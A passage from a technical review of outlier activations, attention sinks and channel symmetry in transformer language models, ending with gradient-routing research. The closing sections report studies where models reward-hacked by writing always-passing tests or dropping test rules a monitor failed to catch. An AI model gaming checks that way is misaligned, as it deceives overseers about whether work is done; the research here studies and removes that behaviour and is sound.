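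Switching optimizers after pretraining seems to matter much less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) used either Adam or Muon for distillation (training on another model's outputs) and fine-tuning, and found only small differences in activation kurtosis. Muon gave lower values on four of eight tasks, Adam gave slightly lower values on two, and the other two were effectively tied. One likely reason is that the model already has outlier channels when this short further training starts, and the training does little to remove them with either optimizer.

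## What do normalization and attention contribute?

The choice of optimizer helps explain why large values line up with single channels, but not why a model produces large values at all. Attention and normalization provide two possible reasons. An attention head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add, and a massive activation marks a token that can receive this attention without harm. A large value also shrinks every other channel when the vector passes through RMSNorm, so it can control the scale of the next block's input. In controlled training runs, changes to the attention or normalization layers have cut the largest activations by a factor of ten or more, sometimes with no loss in quality. Researchers disagree about whether these results mean that outliers are an accident of the design.

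### How an attention head does nothing

Suppose a head copies names from earlier in the text, but there are none so far. Ideally the head would add nothing to the residual stream. But softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the head can't set them all to zero. If it spreads them evenly, it adds an average of every token's value vector, which is mostly noise. It can add close to nothing by giving almost all its weight to one token, called the attention sink, whose value vector is near zero. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, trace this widely discussed explanation to the sum-to-one rule.

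To get most of the attention, the sink's raw score has to be well above the others. If 999 other tokens have a score of 0, a sink with a score of 4 gets only 5 per cent of the attention, while one with a score of 10 gets 96 per cent. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracked these scores while models were trained in 4-bit arithmetic. The largest raw score in softmax attention rose from about 4 to 10 as attention concentrated on fewer tokens.

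Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced the mechanism in a model small enough to analyse fully. Each training sequence began with a start token. Most of the characters after it were drawn based on the previous character, using frequencies estimated from Shakespeare, but each of three trigger characters was followed by a copy of the character before it. In a one-layer model with a single head, the feed-forward block learned the frequencies and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the character it had to copy at triggers, and everywhere else to the start token, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. Removing the head made copying worse than a random guess and left the other predictions unaffected.

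The high score and the small value vector reinforce each other. When the start token's value is small, attending to it does the least damage to the prediction, so training raises its score. Once it receives most of the attention, any nonzero value would disturb many predictions, so training shrinks the value. Guo and colleagues prove that the score grows like half the logarithm of training time in a simplified model where the value is small and constant. The one-layer model they trained had nearly learned both tasks by step 1,000, but the score kept rising and the value kept shrinking well after that.

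Large models show the same pattern. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but becomes active on code. Removing it hurts predictions on code but barely affects predictions on prose. In one layer of OLMo-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, the share of attention going to the first token and full stops climbed early in training and then stayed above 90 per cent.

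Attention sinks may do more than let heads stay idle. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop the tokens' vectors from mixing too much as they pass through many layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words. They also trained a series of models, with 7 billion parameters in the standard configuration, and found that the sink ratio (roughly, the share of heads with a sink) rose from 4.1 to 46.0 per cent as they increased the size of each head from 8 to 128 dimensions. A larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys.

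### How the first token gets its mark

Normalization turns massive activations into nearly the same vector each time, so attention heads can detect the sink token whatever word it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how these activations arise in Llama 2 7B.

The first token can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply a fixed linear map to it, the same in every text, and this map turns the token's vector towards one particular direction. An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along that direction. Like most recent models, Llama uses a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, which makes two linear projections of its input, passes one of them through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the two together. For the channels that spike, the two projections are almost parallel and the nonlinear function changes little, so the product is close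 to a square:

output ≈ λ × (value along the trigger direction)²

Here λ is a large constant that differs between channels. Doubling the input's value along the trigger direction quadruples the output. The affected channels spike together because they have nearly the same trigger direction. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that had received little training.

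Dong and colleagues saw this amplifier develop during training, as the two projections became steadily more parallel. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with an older design (GeLU), a single linear layer, or extra attention layers, massive activations still appeared every time. They peaked at 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GeLU, but at only 688 and 637 with the other two replacements, where they built up gradually over many layers. The feed-forward design therefore affects how large and how sudden the activations are, rather than whether they occur.

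### Giving heads another way to switch off

If massive activations serve to mark a sink, they should shrink when attention heads no longer need one. Guo and colleagues tested this on their copying task by replacing softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. The model learned both tasks within about 200 steps without forming a sink.

Large residual vectors at the start token, which Guo and colleagues call residual-state peaks, appeared only in models with at least three layers. With softmax and Adam, these peaks grew steadily throughout training. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention removed them, as did keeping softmax but replacing Adam with SGD. The attention sinks remained under SGD, so a model can have a sink without a peak. A three-layer model on an artificial task is weak evidence about large language models, but the result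 agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that changing the softmax mainly reduces the spike at the first token.

Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's processed vector. A gate near 0 switches the head off directly. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, gating nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity. Gates computed instead from position or the token's original embedding left strong sinks, presumably because those inputs don't contain enough information to determine whether the head's output is useful.

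How well gating works also depends on other training choices. In a comparison of 125-million-parameter models by He and colleagues, an earlier form of gated attention kept kurtosis at 4.5, on a scale where 1 means no outliers. Kurtosis rose to 28.8 when they turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

A learned sink is an extra parameter b in each head that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

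weight on token j = exp(score j) / (exp(b) + sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

When b is large, the weights on real tokens can all be close to zero. The softmax-1 that Kaul and colleagues used is the same formula with b fixed at 0.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have learned sinks, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that these models have no massive activations. But the survey by Chen and colleagues found a peak activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. The claim that learned sinks remove massive activations is therefore doubtful, because Qiu and colleagues averaged activations over all layers, which would shrink a peak confined to a few layers.

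None of these changes removes outlier channels. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest residual value is only 38.5, but Qiu and colleagues found that channel 1572 is still consistently larger than the rest. They also found outlier channels in models with linear attention, which has no softmax. The idle-head mechanism can't explain a channel that is large at nearly every token.

### How an outlier controls scale

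Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier channels work through RMSNorm. One very large channel raises the root mean square and so reduces all the others, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling.

If a stream has 4,096 channels, all of size 1, its root mean square is 1 and RMSNorm changes nothing. If one channel rises to 1,000, the mean square becomes (4,095 + 1,000,000)/4,096, or about 245, and the root mean square is about 15.7. RMSNorm divides every channel by this value, so the other channels shrink to about 6 per cent of their original size. If the outlier doubles to 2,000, they shrink to about 3 per cent.

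The outlier has to be so large because its square is averaged over all the channels, of which there are 4,096 in this example. A value of 10 raises the root mean square by only about 1 per cent. The value must be about 111 to halve the other channels.

The outlier comes out of the normalization at about 63.9, just below RMSNorm's maximum of 64, the square root of the number of channels. A value that large would dominate the next block's input unless something reduced it. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the gain for the outlier channel was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. That gain would reduce 63.9 to about 0.26, so the outlier's main remaining effect is to have set the scale of the whole vector.

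They also prove a general limit. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, and let ε be the ratio of its gain to the largest gain. Then

size of the output ≤ largest gain × √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

where size means root mean square. In the example, r is 0.998 and ε is 0.004, so the limit is about 0.064, compared with 1 when there is no outlier. By varying the outlier from token to token, a model could vary how strongly each token's vector acts on the next block.

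This kind of rescaling shrinks all the ordinary channels by the same factor. It can weaken or strengthen the signal along an alignment direction, but it doesn't change how the direction is distributed over those channels.

Rescaling may also explain why zeroing a massive activation breaks a model while setting it to its average does not. In the example, zeroing the outlier would make every other channel 15.7 times larger after normalization.

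An older result fits the rescaling explanation less well. Dettmers and colleagues severely damaged model performance by zeroing outlier channels, apparently after normalization. Normalization would already have set the scale by then, so if these channels mattered only through rescaling, zeroing them should have done much less damage. A small normalization gain isn't conclusive either, because large weights in the next matrix could compensate for it.

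### Testing the rescaling account

To test whether models need this rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens each. In some versions they clipped the residual stream, lowering any value above a threshold to that threshold. In others they provided the rescaling another way.

One of these alternatives, PreAffine, multiplies each channel by a learned factor before RMSNorm, so a channel can be moderate in the residual stream and large only inside the normalization step. The other, GatedNorm, multiplies each channel after RMSNorm by a learned gate that depends on the vector, so the model can rescale channels without any outlier.

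| Version of the 2B model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| SwiGLU replaced by a bounded gate | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the standard model at a threshold of 100 or below made training diverge. With gated attention, training still converged at a threshold of 10, and loss rose by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore comes from disturbing attention rather than from losing the outlier channels. The models that converged differ little in loss, and a difference of 0.003 could easily be noise between training runs.

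The pattern across the versions is more persuasive. Suppressing large values without a substitute made the loss slightly worse, while adding a substitute shrank them without a penalty on their size. For example, the bounded feed-forward gate raised the loss by 0.011 in the standard model, but performed slightly better than SwiGLU when combined with gated attention and GatedNorm.

Qiu and colleagues then tried both substitutes in the 24.6-billion-parameter model, which mixes linear and softmax attention and already had gated attention. PreAffine lowered its peak activation from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel stood out any more. The large values had partly moved into the parameters. One learned factor reached 7.19, and the gain after normalization for the same channel was 0.06.

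Quantization hurt the model that moves outliers (PreAffine) more than the one that removes the need for them (GatedNorm). Rounding to 4 bits lowered the PreAffine model's average score on eleven benchmarks from 52.99 to 49.84, a bigger drop than the baseline's, from 52.71 to 50.89. The GatedNorm model started higher, at 54.79, and fell the least, to 53.43.

However, gates can also need extreme inputs. Dong and colleagues found this in a linear-attention model whose gates control how quickly it forgets earlier tokens. The gates needed inputs ranging from about −120 to 80 so that the model could forget almost everything or almost nothing. Such a model may be hard to round accurately even if its residual stream has fewer extreme values.

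### Changing or removing the normalization layers

If outliers work through normalization, the type of normalization should matter. He and colleagues compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a simplified RMSNorm with no gains, in models with 130 million parameters. Outliers developed in every pre-norm model (one that normalizes the input to each block, the usual arrangement) and in models that normalize after each block. The version with no gains had the highest kurtosis, so a model can develop an outlier without a small gain on that channel. He and colleagues report that kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude during training, but their formula can only give values from 1 to 768, the number of channels. They may have plotted the excess over 1.

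The Outlier Protected block omits the usual normalization layers, so an outlier in the residual stream can no longer shrink the other channels that a block reads. The design scales down what each block adds to the residual stream, in inverse proportion to the square root of the model's depth. It also normalizes the queries and keys inside each head, which stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens and destabilizing training.

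The new block matched the standard one in perplexity at 100 million, 320 million and 1.2 billion parameters (both scored 13.9 at 1.2 billion). At 7 billion parameters, in a run of only 6 billion tokens, it kept kurtosis below 10 without slowing training. A larger ε in Adam also kept kurtosis below 10 but slowed training. When He and colleagues rounded 125-million-parameter models to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4 with the standard block and from 15.64 to 16.01 with the new one.

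Kurtosis still rose slightly in the new models, to about 20 at most in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. He and colleagues connect the remaining outliers to how similar the tokens' vectors are. For n tokens and d channels, with activations scaled to an average square of 1, they derive

n²d × kurtosis + overlap between channels = overlap between tokens

where each overlap is a sum of squared inner products. When the tokens' vectors all point in nearly the same direction, the right side is large, so either the kurtosis or the overlap between channels must be large too. In their 1.2-billion-parameter standard model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the one with the most similar tokens.

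The equation helps separate the architecture's role from the optimizer's. Rotating the residual stream leaves the right side unchanged but changes how the left side is divided between its two terms. An architecture that makes tokens similar produces a large shared component, but the equation doesn't determine whether that component lies along one channel or is spread over thousands. That depends on something with preferred axes, such as Adam.

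Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalization in their 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits the size of the block's output. A variant normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each channel separately, so no channel can affect another.

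| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the peak, kept the sinks and performed at least as well as the baseline. The rescaling account does not easily explain the DynamicTanh result, because a model with DynamicTanh cannot use one channel to rescale another.

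Qiu and colleagues got a much worse result from DynamicTanh in their 2-billion-parameter model. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.001, and at 0.0005 the loss ended at 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, about 14 times the rate that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used, and rescaling may matter mainly when training takes large steps. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of DynamicTanh, because the DynamicTanh model trained at about a ninth of the standard model's rate.

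Normalization also limits outliers, because it bounds the size of its output. *MXNorm* (McLean, Prince and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exact root mean square with estimates that need less computation, based on the largest value in each block of channels. An 8-billion-parameter model that used the mean of these maxima ended with a loss of 2.175, while one that used their root mean square reached 2.126, close to RMSNorm's 2.132. In the run that used the mean, the values of a single channel exploded at the same step as the first sudden jump in loss.

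A smaller replica suggested that large outputs caused the training failure. The averaging version estimated the scale accurately until just before training began to fail, but it allowed outputs of up to about 133, compared with 17 for the other estimate and 32 for RMSNorm. This outlier came with a failure, so not every outlier is useful.

### Are outliers an accident or do they do a job?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations and attention sinks occur together because of the pre-norm design, and that neither is necessary for good performance. Their strongest evidence is the normalization comparison, where peak activations fell by more than 97 per cent in one case with no loss in quality. Larger activations also don't reliably indicate a better model. When they turned off weight decay (the steady shrinking of weights during training), the peak rose to 12,275 while perplexity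 worsened from 10.1 to 10.4.

Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers serve a function, because clipping them harms a standard model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) lists further arguments for this view, including a proof that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks in which the correct behaviour depends on a trigger. However, the normalization experiments show that sinks can exist without massive activations, so the proof does not establish that massive activations are also needed.

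Much of the dispute is about what it means for outliers to be necessary. Clipping them shows that a model with the standard architecture relies on them, but models with alternative architectures can do without them. Both results can be true if a standard transformer uses outliers to perform functions that other components could perform instead.

### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula tested a different version of the accident hypothesis. The residual stream has to hold both the model's intermediate work and its final answer. If massive activations are a workaround for the conflict between these two uses, storing the answer separately should make them unnecessary.

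Vemula's architecture has two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream D. They can only add to an answer stream C, from which the model makes its predictions by the end of training. After each block, the answer stream changes as follows:

new C = C + c × P(D)

Here c is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity, copying its input. Vemula trained this model at 160 and 290 million parameters, alongside a standard transformer and one that normalizes its queries and keys. At each size, all the models reached about the same perplexity.

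| 290M model | Stream | Largest channel ÷ median | Concentration on first token | Share of layers with the same top channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | residual | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Normalized queries and keys | residual | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Two streams | scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 | 0.50 |
| Two streams | answer | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Two streams, sparse | answer | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |

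Concentration is the top channel's size at the first token divided by its size over all tokens, so 1 means that the channel is no larger at the first token than overall. The answer stream developed an outlier in the same channel as the scratch stream, strongest at the first token. The 160-million-parameter model gave a similar result. In the "sparse" version, a stronger penalty discouraged the model from writing to the answer stream, and the outlier became more persistent and more concentrated. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer, which supports the view that outliers have a function.

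The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The answer stream is a sum of transformed copies of the scratch stream, and the map between them starts as a plain copy. An outlier in the scratch stream will pass into the answer stream unless training removes it, which would explain why the outlier appears in the same channel in both streams. The effect of sparsity on persistence may also be partly mechanical. If the model rarely writes to the answer stream, the stream barely changes from layer to layer, so its largest channel stays the same.

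"Rebuilt" also overstates the result, because the standard 290-million-parameter model's outlier was not concentrated on the first token. The new outlier was only 7 times the median, while massive activations in larger models are defined by values a thousand times the median. Vemula trained each configuration once.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that outliers exist because one stream has two roles. It is weaker evidence about attention and normalization, because the scratch stream still feeds softmax heads through RMSNorm. If these mechanisms cause outliers, we would expect one in the scratch stream, as the experiment found.

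### How models manage without outliers

Several models without large outliers perform as well as standard ones, including models with the Outlier Protected block, the OrthoAdam models and the Outlier-Safe Pre-Training model. If outliers have a function, these models must either not need it or perform it in some other way.

In some of these designs, it is easy to identify what replaces the outliers. GatedNorm rescales directly, and gated attention lets a head switch off. The Outlier Protected block removes the normalization layer through which an outlier would affect the other channels.

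OrthoAdam and Outlier-Safe Pre-Training are harder to explain, because both keep RMSNorm. But rescaling doesn't require a large channel, because RMSNorm's scaling depends only on the vector's length, which is the same in any orthonormal coordinate system. In the worked example, the model could add a component of length 1,000 along a random direction instead of raising one channel to 1,000. A typical channel would then hold about 15.6 of it, the root mean square would still be about 15.7, and RMSNorm would shrink the rest of the vector to the same 6 per cent of its original size. Kurtosis would be about 3, as in a model with no outliers.

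A standard transformer benefits from keeping the shared direction in a single channel because one small gain can then suppress that channel after normalization. If all channels shared one gain, the next weight matrix would have to filter out the direction instead. This may partly explain why per-channel gains did so much to bring outliers back in the optimizer experiments, although the gain-free models of He and colleagues show that it isn't the whole reason.

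Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam model may have such a spread-out component. Its kurtosis was lower than that of the model trained using SGD with momentum, but its largest activation was more than twice as high. A peak of that size with a kurtosis of only 3 suggests that many channels have fairly large activations. Kurtosis cannot show whether these channels form one shared component, but averaging the residual vectors over many tokens and measuring the length of the result would.

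## Can anyone predict or choose which channels are used?

We can use a training recipe to predict that outlier channels will probably appear, and roughly how many and how large they will be, but not which channels they will be. Before Meta trained LLaMA2-7B, no one could have predicted from its design that the massive activations would appear in channels 1415 and 2533 rather than any other two of the 4,096. The locations depend on the random starting weights, so a second run with a new seed should have its outliers in different channels.

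Choosing which channels a model uses is easier than predicting them. Researchers have made a model store a concept in a residual channel they picked beforehand. They have also confined one alignment behaviour, reward hacking (getting a high score in training by cheating), to neurons they could then delete.

### The permutation argument

Adam's steps depend on how the residual stream is rotated, but not on the order of its channels. If we swap channels 5 and 900 in every matrix that writes to or reads from the stream, and in the normalization gains, the network computes the same function as before. The per-channel gains don't prevent this, as they can for a rotation, because each channel keeps its own gain.

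When the original and the swapped copy are trained on the same batches, they have the same loss. Their gradients therefore contain the same numbers in swapped places, and so do Adam's running averages. Adam computes each weight's step from that weight's own averages and ignores its position. For example, if two weights have m = (2, 6) and √v = (4, 6), the step is (0.5, 1), leaving out the learning rate and ε. After the swap, m = (6, 2) and √v = (6, 4), so the step is (1, 0.5), which is the old step with its entries swapped. The two models are therefore still swapped copies of each other after one step and, by the same reasoning, after any number of steps.

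Developers normally draw the starting weights at random, in the same way for every channel. The swapped starting point is therefore as likely as the original, and the two final models are equally likely too. The same holds for any reordering of the channels. If a recipe reliably produces six outlier channels in a 4,096-channel model, every set of six is equally likely, and channel 1415 has a 6/4,096 chance, or about 0.15 per cent, of being among them.

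This symmetry holds across possible runs, so some channels in a single run can still become outliers. The training recipe can therefore determine any property that doesn't depend on how the channels are numbered, including the number of outliers, their size, the kurtosis, and how concentrated a behaviour's direction is. SGD and Muon have the same symmetry, so switching to either may remove the outliers but won't make their channel numbers predictable.

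Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves a slightly stronger version. With RMSNorm, one can also flip the sign of any channel, and AdamW preserves this symmetry because squaring a gradient removes its sign. Sweeney proves the AdamW result algebraically, assuming exact arithmetic, and does not test it with a training run. Sweeney did test relabelling on finished models from seven architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B, and the output scores changed by at most 0.00013.

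Sweeney also relabelled the channels of TinyLlama-1.1B and converted its steering vectors (directions added to the stream to change behaviour) for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal to match. The vectors' effects stayed the same to within 0.00003, but the ten largest channels in each vector had almost entirely different numbers. A claim such as "refusal uses channel 300" can therefore hold only for one checkpoint and those related to it.

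### Where channels are not alike

The argument fails wherever the design itself refers to channel numbers. The main case is rotary position encoding, which most recent models use. It groups the channels of each query and key into pairs and turns pair i by

angle = position × base^(−2i/h)

where h is the number of channels in the head and the base is often 10,000. With 128 channels, the fastest pair goes round once every six tokens or so, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens.

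In a fast pair, how well a query matches a key depends on the exact distance between the two tokens, while in a slow pair the match hardly changes over thousands of tokens. A large, constant key value is therefore most useful in a slow pair for a head that has to find the first token from anywhere in the text. The largest key values in rotary models do tend to be in slow pairs.

For keys, we can predict the frequency range of the channels with large values, but not which head they are in or which member of a rotary pair gets the large value. Rotating a pair by a quarter turn in both queries and keys leaves their dot product unchanged. This rotation swaps the two members and flips one sign, and Adam's updates work the same way after such a change. Value vectors and the residual stream have no rotary encoding, so we can't use frequency to predict their channels.

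The residual stream also has exceptions. The original transformer added a fixed sine wave to each channel, with a frequency that depended on the channel's number. Some low-precision formats scale neighbouring channels together in blocks, so a channel's neighbours matter, but no block has an advantage over another.

The most important exception for alignment is a non-random starting point. Alignment training begins from a pretrained model whose channels already differ, and nothing reshuffles them.

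### Evidence from seeds and checkpoints

Sweeney tested this by pairing the channels of two checkpoints according to how strongly their activations correlate on the same text, then counting the pairs in which both channels had the same number.

| Checkpoints compared | Relationship | Channels paired with their own number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Base and Instruct | same pretraining | 100% |
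| Qwen2.5-1.5B Base and Math | same pretraining | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | child and parent | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | siblings | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2-1.5B | separate pretraining | 0.2% |

A random pairing of 1,536 channels would get about one right, or 0.07 per cent, so 0.2 per cent is close to chance. The first place to look for which channels are large in a chat model is its base model.

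Few channels in separately trained models have a stable counterpart, even when each channel can be matched with any channel in the other model. Sweeney counted a match as stable only if the partner and sign were the same on three different kinds of text. By this test, 28 of 896 channels passed between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 10 of 2,048 passed between two separately trained TinyLlama models. The method probably missed some real counterparts, since direct matching found only 60.3 per cent of the channels on average in fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correspondence was known.

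These public models also differ in more than their seeds. Sweeney isolated the seed in a small experiment with two 10-million-parameter models trained on the same data. Averaging their weights gave a loss up to 1.68 above the straight line between the two models' losses. Renumbering one model's channels to match the other's before averaging cut this to 0.66, and matching signs as well cut it to 0.42. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from how their channels were numbered, as the permutation argument predicts, but not all of it.

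Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found a deeper difference between seeds, in the directions along which intermediate layers represent concepts. In the 12-layer, 125-million-parameter models Oskin trained, these directions lie nearly at right angles to the directions that the output matrix reads. Oskin compared the concept directions of two models with different seeds, after rotating one model so that their output matrices agreed as well as possible. The concept directions were 89.7° apart on average, compared with 91.4° for a random orientation and about 20° for repeated measurements within one model.

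Lining up the output matrices did not line up the concepts. It would have done so if the seeds had only shuffled the channels. This suggests that the seed determines the directions themselves as well as their labels, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and their output matrices aligned well but imperfectly (R² = 0.81).

### How one channel got its role

The training history of one GPT-2-scale model shows how a random seed can determine which channel is used. At step 600, channel 275 of 768 had the largest average activation just before the output matrix. It had become a measure of the model's uncertainty. The more negative its activation, the closer the model's prediction was to the overall word frequencies in the training data.

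Channel 275's role goes back to a single starting weight. The word "the" made up 3.36 per cent of the training tokens, and the most extreme value in its random starting vector, −3.72, was in channel 275. Because the word is so common, this value pulled the channel's average over real text down to −0.22, while most channels averaged close to zero.

The first step lowered channel 275 in the output vectors of tokens that often follow "the", which tend to include frequent tokens, and raised it in most others. On the second step, the feed-forward blocks began pushing the stream towards the output vectors of likely next tokens, which drove channel 275 further down on 98 per cent of inputs. The channel was now negative almost everywhere, and this strengthened the next update in the same direction.

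Another seed would have given "the" its extreme value in a different channel. Anyone who knows the starting weights and word frequencies can list the most lopsided channels before training begins, but this is a weak prediction. Channel 275 was one of several near the extreme at that point, so the list would only give candidates. The account also covers just one run and lacks the obvious test of resetting the weight for "the" in channel 275 and training again.

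Starting weights can be used to choose the channel, at least in a toy model. When a two-channel model learned digit frequencies by plain gradient descent, ordinary random starting weights spread the pattern over both channels. Setting the first channel's input weights to 10 at the start put the whole pattern in that channel.

### Prescribing a basis through the loss

Oskin tried choosing at a larger scale. Before each run, Oskin drew a random set of 768 perpendicular axes and added a penalty to the training loss, which in essence was

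penalty = sum over the first six layers, and over all pairs of different axes, of (correlation between the two axes)²

The penalty is zero when activity along each axis is uncorrelated with activity along every other axis. Dividing by the size of the activity along each axis, as a correlation does, turned out to be essential. If the penalty uses a single overall ratio instead, a model can lower it by making activity along one direction much larger than the rest, which creates an outlier.

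Seven of eight seeds trained successfully. Their activations had 3 to 28 times less off-diagonal energy (the quantity the penalty targets) in the prescribed axes than in comparison axes. The difference was still about fourfold after Oskin removed the five strongest directions, so a few dominant directions don't explain it.

Quality barely changed. Perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 0.265, compared with 0.266 for ordinary models. The score on BLiMP, a grammar test, was 0.796, just below the reported range of 0.800 to 0.808 for ordinary models, although Oskin places it inside that range.

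The runs also included a fixed rotation halfway up the network and a second penalty, which kept early layers away from the output directions and later layers close to them. The training recipe was fragile, since only five of nine ordinary runs produced a usable model.

Oskin chose a coordinate system, but the penalty does not determine which concept goes on which axis. The axes were random directions rather than single channels, and Oskin tested no alignment behaviours.

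### Gradient routing

To put particular content in a particular place, the training procedure has to know which data carry that content. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, uses labels on the data to decide which parts of the network may learn from each example. At a chosen layer it replaces the activation x with

mask × x + (1 − mask) × stop(x)

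where "stop" leaves the value alone but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to x, so the prediction doesn't change. Where the mask is 0, however, no learning signal gets back through that channel.

In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues applied this to the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Whenever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradient in every channel except channel 0. After training, the output vector most closely aligned with channel 0 was the one for " California", followed by those for tokens they had not routed, such as " Oregon", " Texas" and " Sacramento". Adding a single number to channel 0 made the model write about California. This is consistent with the permutation argument, because the mask treats channel 0 differently from the others.

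Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the capture of related, unlabelled content. Once channel 0 carries a useful feature, it helps predict related text, which leaves less error for other channels to learn from.

Their other language-model experiments routed content to feed-forward neurons so that deleting those neurons would remove it. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 virology tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general text. After brief retraining on general text and two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on general text, so the lasting damage was mostly to virology.

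Later versions are more precise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) blocked weight updates instead of the signal passing through activations. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. After they deleted those parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology training to recover, as many as a model that had never seen biology or its neighbouring subjects. A model that had biology removed by a standard method after training needed 13 million. The compute penalty was about 5 or 6 per cent of training compute.

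Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled content leaks into the weights that remain after removal. They used a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to remove. The remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

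Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject its own small removable module and trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. Across that range, removing a module closely matched training a separate model without the subject's data. The subjects included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are areas of knowledge rather than alignment behaviours.

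### Routing reward hacking

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a behaviour only in a five-by-five grid world, where they separated an agent's habit of going to the wrong square from its habit of going to the right one. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking in language models. The method adds two sets of neurons to every feed-forward block of a pretrained model, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that a monitor flags as cheating update only the deletable neurons, while unflagged attempts update both sets.

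In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both its solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, which the monitor caught, or by removing one of the test's rules, which the monitor missed. Penalizing flagged attempts eliminated the fake tests, but the model then removed the rule on about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts before the marked neurons were deleted. Deleting them brought this close to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Adding and deleting the same neurons without routing left the cheating rate at about 22 per cent.

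Ward and colleagues double the gradient that the deletable neurons receive from flagged attempts. The Adam optimizer would cancel this change in overall scale, because it divides each update by the gradient's recent size. To prevent this, they compute the divisor from the gradient as it was before routing.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30 per cent of the tasks, and a version with the extra neurons but no routing cheated on roughly 80 per cent. These figures come from one run per method. Without the prompt, most of the models rarely cheated, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use.

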